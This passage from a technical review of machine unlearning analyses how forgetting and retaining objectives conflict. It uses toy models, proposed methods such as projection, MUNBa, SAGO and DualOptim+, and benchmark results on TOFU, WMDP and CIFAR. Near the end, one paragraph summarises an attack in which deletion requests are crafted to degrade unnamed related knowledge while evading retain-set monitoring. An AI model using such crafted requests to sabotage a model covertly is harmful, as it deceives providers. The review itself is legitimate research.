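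| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Drift after unlearning | Accuracy after brief further training | Drift after brief further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 14.4% | 6.9 | 65.2% | 1.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.2% | 8.8 | 65.0% | 1.1 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0% | 121.5 | 1.8% | 95.3 |

All three models look ruined after unlearning, but only the one trained at the highest learning rate failed to recover. Its drift is about 14 times that of the model trained at the middle rate. The measurement is noisy, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 60 to 183 for the largest value, but even 60 is far above the other two values. A second measure, which compares the overall structure of the activations, stayed low for the model that failed to recover and rose again for the other two.

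Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to where the weights change. A small change near the output can shift the answer probabilities enough to ruin accuracy, while the earlier layers still process the input much as before. A little training can undo this damage, but it can also bring back the removed knowledge. Large changes in many layers compound because each layer works on the altered output of the one before.

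Damage can also be lasting in a very small model, for a reason unrelated to the size of the changes. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues constructed a classifier with two parameters, eight positive examples and six negative ones. Four of the positives lie at the same point, and two of those four are to be deleted. A retrained model keeps the original boundary and gets 11 of the remaining 12 examples right. In gradient difference, the two deleted examples cancel the two that stay, so that point has no effect on the objective. The best boundary for the other ten examples misclassifies the two remaining positives at that point and gets 10 of 12 right. This boundary is at a local minimum of the retain loss, where every small step raises the loss, so ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set leaves the model there.

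## When forgetting and retaining really conflict

The second premise of the ICML argument is that the forgetting and retaining losses are often "diametrically opposed". This is plausible for gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the data to be forgotten while gradient descent lowers a similar loss on the data to be retained. But each loss is only a proxy for a goal, so the losses can conflict even when the goals don't.

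### The objection from retraining

When the request is to delete data, the goal is the model obtained by retraining without that data. Retraining only lowers the retain loss. If client A leaves, the retrained model is at w = 1, which is also the best possible value for client B. Deletion and retention therefore have the same target here, and the conflict comes entirely from the ascent term, which raises the loss on the deleted data.

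Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derived how far the ascent term carries a model away from that target. For linear regression with one example to forget, and λ again the weight on ascent, some output a ends up differing from the retrained model's by

gap = λ k_a e / (1 − λ k_f).

Here e is the retrained model's error on the forgotten example. The self-leverage k_f is how far the prediction for that example moves under a unit push along its own gradient, while the retain loss opposes that push. The cross-leverage k_a is how far output a moves under the same push. A steeply curved retain loss makes both small. For clients A and B, the retain loss has curvature 4, so both leverages are ¼. With e = 1, the gap is λ/(4 − λ), the same overshoot as before. On the forgotten example, the gap vanishes only if λ is zero or the retrained model fits that example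 perfectly.

Overshooting is easy to produce. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearning methods on 200 deletion requests. Thirty steps of gradient ascent pushed the loss on the deleted data to 3.08 times the retrained model's value and raised test error by 8.3 percent.

It is hard to know when to stop unlearning, because only retraining would reveal the right loss for each deleted example. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) calls this the "missing targets" problem. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues add that examples seem to unlearn at different rates, so even a well-chosen stopping time would be too late for some and too early for others.

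### Why the retain loss gives so little direction

Training on the retain set alone may barely change a large network, because its retain loss is already close to the minimum. In *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) consider a model that fits every training example exactly. It minimizes the retain loss but still contains what it learned from the forget set. The loss gradients on both sets are zero, so an update based on them doesn't change the model, apart from any random noise the method adds.

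Two parameters are enough to show the problem. Let the retain and forget losses be

L_R = ½(w₁ − 1)² and L_F = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)².

Training on both losses gives (1, 1), where both are zero. Training on L_R alone from (0, 0) gives (1, 0), because w₂ never receives a gradient. Unlearning should therefore keep w₁ at 1 and lower w₂ from 1 to 0.

Real training stops slightly short of a perfect fit, so suppose the model is at (1, 0.9). The retain gradient is still zero. The gradient of L_F is (−0.1, −0.1), so an ascent step lowers both parameters by the same amount. Fulfilling the request requires lowering w₂, but lowering w₁ damages the model.

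A test for gradient conflict would not have predicted this, because the retain gradient is zero at w₁ = 1, and so is its inner product with any other gradient. The harm comes from curvature. The retain loss rises on both sides of w₁ = 1, so an ascent step of size η from that point adds 0.005η² to it. The table shows the damage accumulated by the time w₂ reaches 0, assuming very small steps.

| Update from (1, 0.9) | w₁ when w₂ reaches 0 | Retain loss there |
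|---|---|---|
| Ascent alone | 0.10 | 0.405 |
| Descent-ascent, λ = 1 | 0.40 | 0.177 |
| Descent-ascent, λ = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| Descent-ascent, λ = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00005 |

With a small λ, w₁ has time to return under the retain loss, so the path passes close to the retrained model. But it gets there slowly (λ = 0.1 takes about 13 times as long as λ = 1) and doesn't stop there. At (1, 0) the ascent gradient is ten times as large as it was at the start, and for every positive λ the combined loss keeps falling as w₂ goes to minus infinity. The right place to stop is where L_F = 0.5, but neither loss has a feature that marks that point.

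The training procedure determines the correct value of w₂. If retraining had started at (0, 0.5), it would have ended at (1, 0.5). Block and colleagues fix the value by adding a rule that selects the simplest model that fits the retain set. If "simplest" means the smallest sum of squared parameters, the rule gives (1, 0).

Ordinary training often includes a mild version of this rule, a small penalty on parameter size. Adding (r/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to the retain loss, with r = 0.01, gives it a single minimum at about (0.99, 0). Plain retain training now reaches that minimum from (1, 1), and the objection from retraining holds exactly. But with a step size of 0.1, w₂ takes about 690 steps to halve, while an error in w₁ takes about 7.

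Adding a little ascent to speed this up can push the weights past the retrained model. The retain loss is nearly flat in w₂, so the self-leverage is about 101, compared with ¼ for clients A and B. The combined objective has a minimum only if λ is below 0.0099. Even at λ = 0.005, that minimum is at (0.98, −1.02), about as far beyond the retrained model as the original model was short of it.

The goal in the objection is right, but it is hard to reach, as the reply says. This is also true for larger models. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) describes how fine-tuning on retained data preserves a model's usefulness but largely fails to make it forget, and reproduces the effect in a simplified theoretical setting.

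*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves that a single properly scaled ascent step can remove one data point and closely approximate a model retrained on the remaining data. The result covers linear models and two-layer networks with high-dimensional data. High dimensionality probably helps because random points tend to be nearly at right angles, so removing one hardly changes the predictions for the others. In the two-parameter example, however, the forget example shares w₁ with the retain set, and no single ascent step from (1, 0.9) can lower w₂ without also lowering w₁.

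### How opposed the measured gradients are

Zhong and colleagues compared the gradients of the forgetting and retaining objectives while making Phi-1.5 forget a tenth of the fictitious authors in TOFU. They measured cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. The similarity between the two gradients fluctuated strongly throughout training, both for refusal targets and for methods that don't prescribe an answer. The similarity between separate running averages of each objective's past gradients was close to zero.

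Diametrically opposed gradients would have given values near −1. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the gradients are "not always conflicting", especially late in training, and built their optimizer around that observation. The wording in their appendix is much stronger than their measurements support.

A similarity near zero is weak evidence of any relationship, since two random directions in a space of more than a billion dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, but it is more informative late in training. At a minimum of the summed loss, the two full gradients must cancel, as the clients' gradients do at a federated optimum, so they are either exactly opposite or both zero. A similarity near zero late in training therefore suggests either that training hasn't reached a minimum or that both gradients are so small that batch noise dominates. In the second case, the model would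 have found a way to satisfy both losses.

Chen and colleagues worked out how strongly the forgetting and retaining gradients must oppose each other before a single small step unavoidably harms retention. Suppose the step has a limited length and must raise the forget loss by at least a fraction q of the most that a step of that length could achieve. Their thresholds can be written in terms of s, the cosine similarity between the two gradients. If s is at least q, an ordinary training step on the retain set already forgets enough. If s is below −√(1 − q²), every step that forgets enough also raises the retain loss.

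| Required share of the fastest forgetting, q | Retain training is enough if s is at least | Harm is unavoidable if s is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.866 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.436 |

When the gradients' similarity is near zero, some step nearly always forgets without harming the retain set. A modest demand becomes impossible to meet only when the gradients are close to opposite. This agrees with the weaker reading of the second premise, that the gradients conflict without being exactly opposite.

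The calculation uses only slopes, so it holds only for small moves, and Chen and colleagues therefore repeat it at every step. At (1, 0.9) it predicts no rise in the retain loss. But one ascent step, however small, moves w₁ below 1, which makes the retain gradient nonzero and the similarity −0.71. Near the minimum of the retain loss, the retain gradient is so short that tiny movements can change its direction completely, which may partly explain why Zhong and colleagues' measurements were so unstable. Even at −0.71 the conflict is avoidable, because lowering w₂ alone raises the forget loss at 71 percent of the maximum rate without changing the retain loss.

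### What makes a forget set hard

In the two-parameter example, the forget and retain sets share w₁, while w₂ holds what the model learned only from the forget set. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) studied counterparts of both in image classifiers. They scored each method by how closely its accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets matched the retrained model's, so forgetting too much did not improve a method's score.

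The first factor is entanglement, or how much the forget and retain sets overlap in the network's embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers a network computes from an image before choosing a class. The entanglement score divides the spread of the embeddings within the forget and retain sets by the distance between the two sets' centers, so broad sets with nearby centers score high. The team built forget sets of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images with average scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every method did worse on the most entangled set than on the least entangled one.

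Methods that train the network on wrong labels for the forget set were the worst affected. The likely reason is that if a deleted image and a retained image have nearly the same embedding, training the network to label the deleted one a truck will make it label the retained one a truck too.

The second factor is memorization. The memorization score of a training image is the probability that a network trained with it predicts its label, minus the same probability for a network trained without it. An ordinary picture of a frog scores near zero, while a mislabeled picture can score near one because the network can learn the wrong label only from that picture.

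Most methods did worse as memorization increased. When the forget set contained only the least memorized images, the original model already behaved much like the retrained one, so leaving it unchanged was among the best options. The relabeling methods did better as memorization increased. They sharply cut accuracy on the forget set, which is roughly what retraining does for memorized images, but far too much for images that a retrained model would still classify correctly.

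High memorization makes unlearning hard because the model has to change more to forget the data, while entanglement means that those changes also disturb what it should retain. The experiment didn't fully separate the two effects, because all three of its memorization groups were fairly entangled with the retain set.

Chen and colleagues tested similarity more directly. They took a forget set drawn from a single CIFAR-10 class and replaced a growing share of it with images from the whole dataset. Their measure of hardness, the inner product of the two ordinary loss gradients, rose with that share, with a correlation of about 0.99. All the methods they tested performed worse as hardness rose. Gradient difference improved both objectives at once when the forget set came from a single class. When the forget set was completely random, even their own method harmed performance on the retain set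 if they made it keep forgetting.

Random deletion seems to be the hardest request here because Chen and colleagues measured forgetting by how much the loss on the forget set rose. Raising that loss is hard for a random set, but deletion doesn't require it. If a model were retrained without those images, its loss on them would hardly rise, since most of them are barely memorized.

Predicting which retained examples will suffer is harder in language models. *Loss is Not Behavior* tested leverage scores, computed before any unlearning, on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The rank correlation between the scores and the disturbance to each retained example was between 0.26 and 0.49. The scores predicted the disturbance far better than chance, but only about as well as each example's loss or the length of its gradient.

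### Damage to close neighbors

Average accuracy on the retain set can hide most of the harm. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad categories, each made up of five narrower classes. They then tried to remove aquarium fish from the "fish" category while keeping the other four kinds of fish. The table gives accuracy on test images.

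| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 62.3% | 77.8% | 83.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 56.0% | 59.0% | 80.6% |
| SalUn (relabeling) | 3.0% | 34.9% | 71.8% |
| DELETE (distillation) | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

DELETE removed almost all of the network's ability to recognize aquarium fish, and nearly all of its ability to recognize other fish. Those other fish make up only 4 of the 99 retained classes, so average retain accuracy fell by 6 points, from 85 to 79 percent. The last row shows that the network could stop recognizing one kind of fish and still recognize the others, so much of the conflict came from the methods rather than the task.

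Accuracy on the neighbors still fell when they were more similar to the forget set. In a test on celebrity photographs, the forget set differed from its neighbors only in whether the person was young or wore glasses. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy to zero on both the forget set and its neighbors, while leaving it at 91 percent on the other classes. Cheng and colleagues' method kept 75 percent accuracy on the neighbors, down from 90, but the model still recognized a quarter of the images it was supposed to forget.

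These experiments also seek a different result from the one retraining would produce. Cheng and colleagues state that they aim to reduce performance on the forget set as far as possible. A network trained without aquarium fish, but with sharks, rays, trout and flatfish, would probably still put many aquarium fish in the "fish" category. Reducing accuracy on aquarium fish to zero means teaching the network that they are not fish, which conflicts with the retain set more than deleting the pictures would.

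### Deleting data and removing an ability

How much forgetting conflicts with retaining depends on whether the request is to forget a random sample, a whole class or a dangerous ability.

Forgetting and retaining hardly conflict when the forget set is a random sample, because the retrained model still handles most of it correctly. *Loss is Not Behavior* reports that, for a small network trained on handwritten digits, the average loss on a random forget set was about 0.33 near the retrained model. That loss corresponds to a probability of roughly 72 percent for the correct label.

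For a whole class, the same loss was about 4.4, or a probability of roughly 1 percent, because a network trained without the digit 7 has not learned to predict "7". Unlearning can therefore raise the loss for much longer before it should stop. The two requests differed mainly in the retrained model's error on the forget set, which was 4.6 times as large for a class. The estimated self-leverage and cross-leverage were only 57 and 32 percent larger.

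An unlearning method can reach the right loss on the deleted class without matching the retrained model's outputs. A network can be wrong about a 7 in many ways, and only some of them resemble the errors of a network trained without 7s. Four methods ended with almost the same loss on the deleted class, between 4.37 and 4.40, and all had zero accuracy on it. But the typical difference between their outputs and the retrained model's was 58 times as large for the worst of the four as for the best.

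The last kind of request is to remove an ability. The WMDP benchmark, for instance, uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. Developers who use it want a model that cannot answer such questions, whichever documents the knowledge came from. Retraining without a few of those documents cannot serve as the standard for success, because the model could learn the same facts from other documents or work them out from ordinary science. Deleting every relevant text might meet the goal, but some of those texts also teach things the model should know.

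A change to the two-parameter example shows what happens then. Suppose the retain set also needs w₂ = 1, so that its loss is

½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²,

and the dangerous ability still depends on w₁ + w₂ being close to 2. Retraining without the forget set now gives (1, 1), the original model. As a deletion request, this would require no change at all. As a request to remove the ability, it has an unavoidable price. Lowering w₁ + w₂ by an amount d adds at least d²/4 to the retain loss, and no choice of method, step size or stopping time can reduce that. Here the two goals themselves conflict, as the second premise says.

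Unlike the model in this example, a large network can learn to recognize dangerous questions and refuse them. This protects the retained abilities because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, but further training may bring that knowledge out again. Whether this counts as success depends on whether the request was to change the model's behavior or to remove what it knows.

Some requests fall between deletion and removal. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on data in which every comment mentioning LGBTQ groups was labeled "normal", even the toxic ones, and then tried to undo the effect of the wrong labels. Retraining without the mislabeled comments might not have been enough, because every remaining comment about these groups would still be labeled normal. The relabeling method SalUn cut the share of toxic comments classified as normal from 78 to 12 percent, but the classifier's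 accuracy on harmless comments about the same groups fell from 95 to 58 percent. Another method, GDR, cut the share of toxic comments classified as normal to 20 percent and kept accuracy on the harmless ones at 84 percent, so here too much of the lost accuracy was avoidable.

The second premise is therefore false for data deletion as a goal, true for some losses used to pursue it, and sometimes true for removing an ability. The unlearning experiments in the ICML paper are not clear cases of an unavoidable conflict. Removing fictitious authors from TOFU is data deletion, where the standard is a retrained model. Refusing questions about 20 real people is closer to removing an ability, but it doesn't require losing any general knowledge.

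## Methods built to reconcile forgetting with retaining

Unless the gradients of the forget and retain losses point in nearly opposite directions, some small steps forget without harming the retain set. Several recent methods look for such steps by keeping both losses and changing how their gradients combine into an update.

### Removing the part that conflicts

Suppose the retaining loss falls fastest along r = (1, 0) and the forgetting loss along u = (−0.6, 0.8). The inner product is −0.6, so a step along u alone harms retention. Projection subtracts from u its component along r:

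u − (u·r/‖r‖²) r = (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 (1, 0) = (0, 0.8).

A small step along (0, 0.8) leaves the retaining loss unchanged to first order and still lowers the forgetting loss. If the inner product isn't negative, u stays as it is. This technique, PCGrad, comes from research on training one model for several tasks.

Projection isn't necessary in this case, because the plain sum of the two directions, (0.4, 0.8), lowers both losses equally fast. But the plain sum can fail when one gradient is much longer than the other. If u were three times as long, the sum would be (−0.8, 2.4), which raises the retaining loss. Projecting u first and then adding r gives (1, 2.4), which lowers it. Such an imbalance is common in unlearning, because ascent gradients grow as the model forgets and retain gradients are short near a minimum.

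Projection can slow forgetting. When both directions have length 1, adding r to the projected direction gives (1, 0.8), which lowers the forgetting loss only a tenth as fast as the plain sum does.

For clients A and B, projection removes the final overshoot. Past w = 1, the forgetting and retaining directions are exactly opposite, so projection deletes the forgetting step and leaves only the retaining one. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, w briefly passes 1, then turns back and converges to 1, the retrained model, instead of 1.333.

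Projection uses only gradients, so a large step can still harm retained knowledge. *UNO* (2025), which studies generative models, reports that projecting before gradient ascent reduces over-forgetting but still requires careful tuning of the step size.

### A bargain between the two losses

Wu and Harandi, in *MUNBa*, prove that a direction improving both objectives exists unless the two gradients are exactly opposed. The proof is short. Scale both descent directions to length 1, let s be their cosine similarity, and mix them with weight a on retention and 1 − a on forgetting. When s is negative, both losses fall if

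−s/(1 − s) < a < 1/(1 − s).

At s = −0.6, any a between 0.375 and 0.625 works. At s = −0.99 the range shrinks to about 0.4975 to 0.5025, and at −1 it is empty.

To choose among the compromises, Wu and Harandi borrow from John Nash's theory of bargaining. They treat forgetting and retention as two players, each of whom gains when the update d points its way, and pick the d of limited length that maximizes the product of the gains, (r·d)(u·d). The product is zero if either player gains nothing, which favors balanced updates. The solution is d = αr + βu, where

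α‖r‖² + β(r·u) = 1/α and β‖u‖² + α(r·u) = 1/β.

These equations give α = 1/(‖r‖√(1 + s)) and β = 1/(‖u‖√(1 + s)), so the method rescales both gradients to the same length and adds them. The bargaining mainly prevents the longer gradient from dominating. In the example, the update points along (0.4, 0.8) whether u has length 1 or length 3.

Wu and Harandi's published closed formula for the weights doesn't satisfy their own equations. It makes the forgetting weight too small by a factor of 1 − s², and when s is below about −0.62, the update would increase the forgetting loss. However, they measured nearly equal contributions from the two gradients during training, so their code may well have used the correct weights.

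### Forgetting that survives a retaining step

Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, use two levels of updating. They first take a trial step on the retain set,

θ′ = θ − α∇L_retain(θ),

and then update θ to reduce L_retain(θ) + L_forget(θ′). The forgetting loss is thus measured after the trial step, so forgetting that a little retain training would undo counts for less. For small α, the objective is approximately

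L_retain(θ) + L_forget(θ) − α∇L_forget(θ)·∇L_retain(θ).

The last term favors parameters at which the two gradients agree, whereas projection takes the gradients at the current parameters and modifies them.

For clients A and B with λ = 1, a trial step of size 0.1 moves the minimum from 1.333 to 1.165. A step of size 0.25 moves it to exactly 1, because that step takes B to its optimum from any starting point. The best step size α depends on the curvature of the retain loss, which varies across directions in a real network. In Patel and Qiu's experiments, α = 0.01 worked best, and larger values could make unlearning unstable.

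Both methods were tested on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of 307 celebrities. The table shows the average gap from the retrained model, in percentage points, across four measures: accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, and the result of an attack designed to detect whether the forgotten images were in the training data. The plain sum is Patel and Qiu's own baseline.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 10% of images | CIFAR-10, 50% of images | Faces, 10% of people | Faces, 50% of people |
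|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of losses | 3.15 | 3.51 | 0.17 | 18.70 |
| Two-level update | 0.89 | 2.62 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| MUNBa | 0.97 | 5.18 | 0.10 | 0.97 |

In removing a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, the plain sum forgot too little. Its accuracy on them was 98.8 percent, compared with 94.8 for the retrained model. In removing half of the people, it forgot too much, and test accuracy fell to 45.2 percent, compared with 88.1 for the retrained model and 91.6 for the two-level update. On the harder CIFAR-100, the two-level update barely narrowed the gap with the retrained model when a tenth of the images were removed (3.96 compared with 4.28), but halved it when half were removed.

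Wu and Harandi compared MUNBa with other complete methods, so their results don't show how much bargaining contributed. On the first CIFAR-10 task, MUNBa's closest competitor was the relabeling method SalUn, with a gap of 1.24. When half the images were removed, SalUn did better than MUNBa, with a gap of 2.18, according to the paper's supplement.

Small differences in such tables deserve little weight, because tuning a baseline can evidently matter more than the choice between two good methods. When half of the people are removed, SalUn's gap is 2.01 in Wu and Harandi's results and 14.45 in Patel and Qiu's, although both report the same figures for the retrained model.

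### Putting retention first

In *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) treat retention as the main task and allow forgetting only where it does not harm retention. Their method, SAGO, compares the forgetting and retaining gradients one parameter at a time. It uses the forgetting gradient where their signs agree and the retaining gradient where they differ.

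Suppose the retaining direction is (1, 1) and the forgetting direction is (−3, 1). SAGO takes the first number from retention and the second from forgetting, which gives (1, 1). Projection followed by addition gives (−1, 3), which lowers the retaining loss overall but moves the first parameter against the retaining direction. SAGO never moves a parameter against that direction, but this guarantee covers only retention. SAGO's step of (1, 1) has an inner product of −2 with the forgetting direction, so it would undo some forgetting.

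AND-masking, a stricter related method, changes a parameter only if all the gradients have the same sign for that parameter. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) derives the same rule by treating unlearning as a constrained optimization problem.

Xiao and colleagues tested SAGO on the biology questions in WMDP, using the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, and on removing knowledge of 50 famous people from Llama 3. The results below use a variant of NPO as the forgetting loss. All figures are out of 100.

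| Gradient combination | WMDP biology | MMLU | People to forget | Neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 59.8 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| Plain sum | 26.1 | 26.7 | 9.0 | 44.9 |
| Projection | 28.7 | 56.4 | 13.3 | 53.5 |
| SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | 12.9 | 56.9 |

Random guessing scores about 25 percent on WMDP and MMLU, so the plain sum destroyed nearly everything that MMLU measures. Projection kept most of it with almost as much forgetting, so removing the biology knowledge did not require that collapse. SAGO scored only one point higher than projection on MMLU. It improved more on the neighbors, but the model still lost 28 points there.

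The forgetting and retention gradients in these experiments conflicted more than the ones Zhong and colleagues measured on TOFU. During gradient difference on WMDP's computer security questions, the average cosine similarity between the two gradients was −0.40. Even so, an update that gave retention any weight between about 0.29 and 0.71 would improve both losses.

### DualOptim+ step by step

DualOptim+ changes the optimizer's running average of past gradients, not the gradients themselves. If forgetting and retaining share one average, past gradients from each objective affect the other's updates. If they have separate averages, as in the earlier DualOptim, neither objective can use what the two have in common. DualOptim+ combines a shared average, the base B, with a separate correction for each objective, the residuals Δ_forget and Δ_retain.

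1. Take a batch from either the forget set or the retain set, and compute the gradient g of the corresponding loss.
2. Update that loss's residual: Δ ← 0.9Δ + 0.1(g − B).
3. Move the parameters in the direction of −(B + Δ).
4. Update the base: B ← 0.9B + 0.1g.

The algorithm also corrects B and Δ for having started at zero. The underlying optimizer, AdamW, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so DualOptim+ splits the running average of squared gradients in the same way. The TOFU experiments used five retaining steps after each forgetting step.

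Suppose a parameter's forgetting gradient is always −1 and its retaining gradient is always +1. At the forgetting step, B settles at about 0.75 and Δ_forget at −1.75, which add up to the forgetting gradient, −1. A single shared average would be about +0.57 at that step, so even the forgetting step would move the parameter toward retention. But without AdamW's scaling, both schemes would move the parameter by the same total over all six steps. Any benefit must therefore come from that scaling or from gradients that change during training, as they do in practice.

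The next table gives utility on TOFU when Zhong and colleagues trained the models to answer "I don't know".

| Model and share forgotten | Joint | Alternating, shared average | Alternating, separate averages | DualOptim+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 1% | 38.62 | 73.93 | 73.83 | 77.40 |
| Llama 2, 5% | 55.63 | 73.93 | 73.64 | 75.91 |
| Llama 2, 10% | 57.15 | 73.98 | 73.15 | 75.46 |
| Phi-1.5, 1% | 18.61 | 48.14 | 46.46 | 47.69 |
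| Phi-1.5, 5% | 36.26 | 47.81 | 49.50 | 51.52 |
| Phi-1.5, 10% | 33.92 | 49.54 | 50.25 | 51.32 |

Most of the improvement comes from alternating the updates instead of making them jointly. On Llama 2 with 1 percent forgotten, alternation added 35 points to utility and DualOptim+ added another 3.5. Forgetting stayed about as strong, with the two forgetting scores averaging 72.7 for joint updates, 74.2 for alternating updates and 72.6 for DualOptim+.

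With low-rank adapters (LoRA), the update schedule made little difference on the same task. Joint updates scored 73.07, alternating updates 74.57, and DualOptim+ 73.87.

### Damage from the update procedure

All the Llama 2 runs with 1 percent forgotten used the same losses, data and starting model, yet utility ranged from 38.62 to 77.40. The joint update procedure therefore lost at least half of the utility that DualOptim+ preserved, and the objectives alone did not make that loss unavoidable. Client drift is a similar kind of damage, since FedAvg settles at 0.8 with one local step and at 0.604 with ten on the same two client losses.

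In both problems, updating on one objective at a time does harm only when the objectives conflict. Identical clients don't drift, no matter how many local steps they take. When Zhong and colleagues trained Llama 2 on code, science questions and arithmetic, three tasks that conflict less, alternating updates scored about the same on average as joint ones (65.22 and 65.05).

But the two problems call for opposite remedies. A joint update follows the gradient of the summed loss, as FedAvg does with a single local step. That version of FedAvg reached the right answer for clients A and B, but joint updates produced the worst models in unlearning. Either they lead to a poor local minimum, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, or a low sum of training losses is a poor indicator of utility. In the second case, federated corrections would not help, because they are meant to bring training closer to the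 minimum of that sum.

Alternation takes five retaining steps for every forgetting step, so its advantage may come simply from giving retention five times the weight. Zhong and colleagues' experiments on Phi-1.5, with 5 percent forgotten, allow a rough test. Cutting the forgetting weight to 0.2 in joint updates creates the same five-to-one ratio, and it raised utility from 36.90 to 41.78, compared with 47.81 for alternation. Reweighting therefore recovered a little less than half of alternation's gain over the default joint method. This fraction is only approximate, because the figures come from separate sets of runs, between which the default joint method's refusal score differed by 8 points.

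Another result is more direct evidence against the reply. Alternation with one retaining step per forgetting step had an overall score (the average of forgetting and utility) of 55.82, and using five retaining steps raised it only to 56.28. The best joint run, across all the weights and learning rates tried, scored 53.76.

Alternation also takes fewer forgetting steps than joint training, which could explain its higher utility. Out of 300 updates, it makes 50 forgetting steps with five retaining steps for each forgetting step, and 150 at one to one, while joint training uses the forgetting loss in all 300. Halving the joint learning rate didn't raise utility, which makes this explanation less likely, but a shorter joint run would be a better control.

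A better procedure helped much less with the 20 real people than on TOFU. With refusal targets, alternation raised utility only from 27.38 to 29.19, and DualOptim+ raised it to 27.96. A version of DualOptim+ that stores its averages with 8 bits per number did best, at 33.36. With entropy targets, though, DualOptim+ nearly doubled the joint result, from 24.53 to 48.40. One likely reason for the difference from TOFU is that the retain data covered all the remaining authors there but only 20 neighbors for the real people.

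### Where to stop and what to protect

All these methods choose a direction for each step, but none determines when the model has forgotten enough. Projection stopped at the right place for clients A and B only because any further forgetting would have harmed B. In the earlier example with two parameters, the retained model needs w₁ = 1 and should end with w₂ = 0. The retain loss does not depend on w₂, so it cannot determine where w₂ should stop.

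In the two-weight example, projection and SAGO take the same path when they start from (1, 0.9) with a step size of 0.1. Their first step lowers w₁ to 0.99, because at that point the conflict shows up only in the curvature. After that they protect w₁ and lower only w₂, as the request requires. But w₂ passes 0 on the 24th step and reaches about −1.7 ten steps later, while the retain loss stays close to zero. A large network probably has many directions like w₂. Wu and Harandi's proof that MUNBa converges doesn't apply here, because it assumes the losses are bounded below, which is false for gradient ascent.

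In practice, researchers choose the stopping point. Xiao and colleagues adjusted the loss weights, learning rates and, where necessary, the amount of training until the methods had similar forgetting scores before comparing retention. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) describes the lack of reliable stopping criteria as a general weakness of unlearning objectives. The method in *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) stops when a forgetting score, such as verbatim recall of the deleted text, drops below a threshold, and otherwise lets another layer of the model change. This rule is workable, but someone still has to choose the threshold without a retrained model for comparison.

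A good stopping rule also cannot make up for a bad update direction. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) adds a final training stage to several unlearning methods and varies when it ends. When this stage followed gradient difference, utility was zero whether the stage was shortened or ended at a chosen depth of forgetting.

The retain data must also represent everything the model should keep, because a projected step protects only the abilities that affect the retain gradient. Methods that work without the original retain data still need substitutes, such as synthetic examples, to compute that gradient.

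Wu and Harandi's tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, show that a narrow retain set can be misleading. They made CLIP forget one breed in a set of pet photographs. A method called Scissorhands, which also projects gradients, raised accuracy on the retained breeds from 78 to 98 percent but lowered it from 60 to 38 percent on ImageNet, a much broader collection of photographs. Wu and Harandi suspect that the method's initial trimming of weights caused the drop. MUNBa kept ImageNet accuracy at 59 percent with equally narrow retain data.

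An attacker can exploit gaps in what the retain group covers. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) studies deletion requests chosen to damage related knowledge that the requests don't name. As gradient ascent went from one pass over the data to eight, the drop in the model's score on that knowledge grew from 0.066 to 0.855, slightly more than the drop on the data named in the requests. The drop on the retain group reached only 0.135, so a provider that monitored only that group would have seen little of the damage.

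## Federated corrections applied to unlearning

Projection protects only the abilities that the retain data cover. FedProx's proximal term needs no data, because it penalizes parameters for moving, whatever their function. An unlearning method could use the same term to limit damage. FedProx measures movement from the current global model, which changes each round, but the natural reference point for unlearning is the model as it was before the deletion request.

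### A proximal term around the original model

When client A leaves, the original model is at w = 0.8 and the retrained model at w = 1. Adding a proximal term to gradient difference gives the objective

2(w − 1)² − (λ/2)w² + (μ/2)(w − 0.8)².

If μ is greater than λ − 4, this is lowest at

w = (4 + 0.8μ)/(4 − λ + μ).

| Strength μ | Lowest point, λ = 1 | A's loss (forget), λ = 1 | B's loss (retain), λ = 1 | Lowest point, λ = 5 |
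|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 0.889 | 0.222 | none |
| 2 | 1.120 | 0.627 | 0.029 | 5.600 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0 | 2.000 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.426 | 0.012 | 1.333 |
| 25 | 0.857 | 0.367 | 0.041 | 1.000 |
| Unlimited | 0.800 | 0.320 | 0.080 | 0.800 |

The term does prevent runaway ascent, because with λ = 5, any μ above 1 gives the objective a minimum. But that minimum can still be a terrible model, like the one at 5.6. As μ grows, the minimum moves toward 0.8, where nothing has been unlearned.

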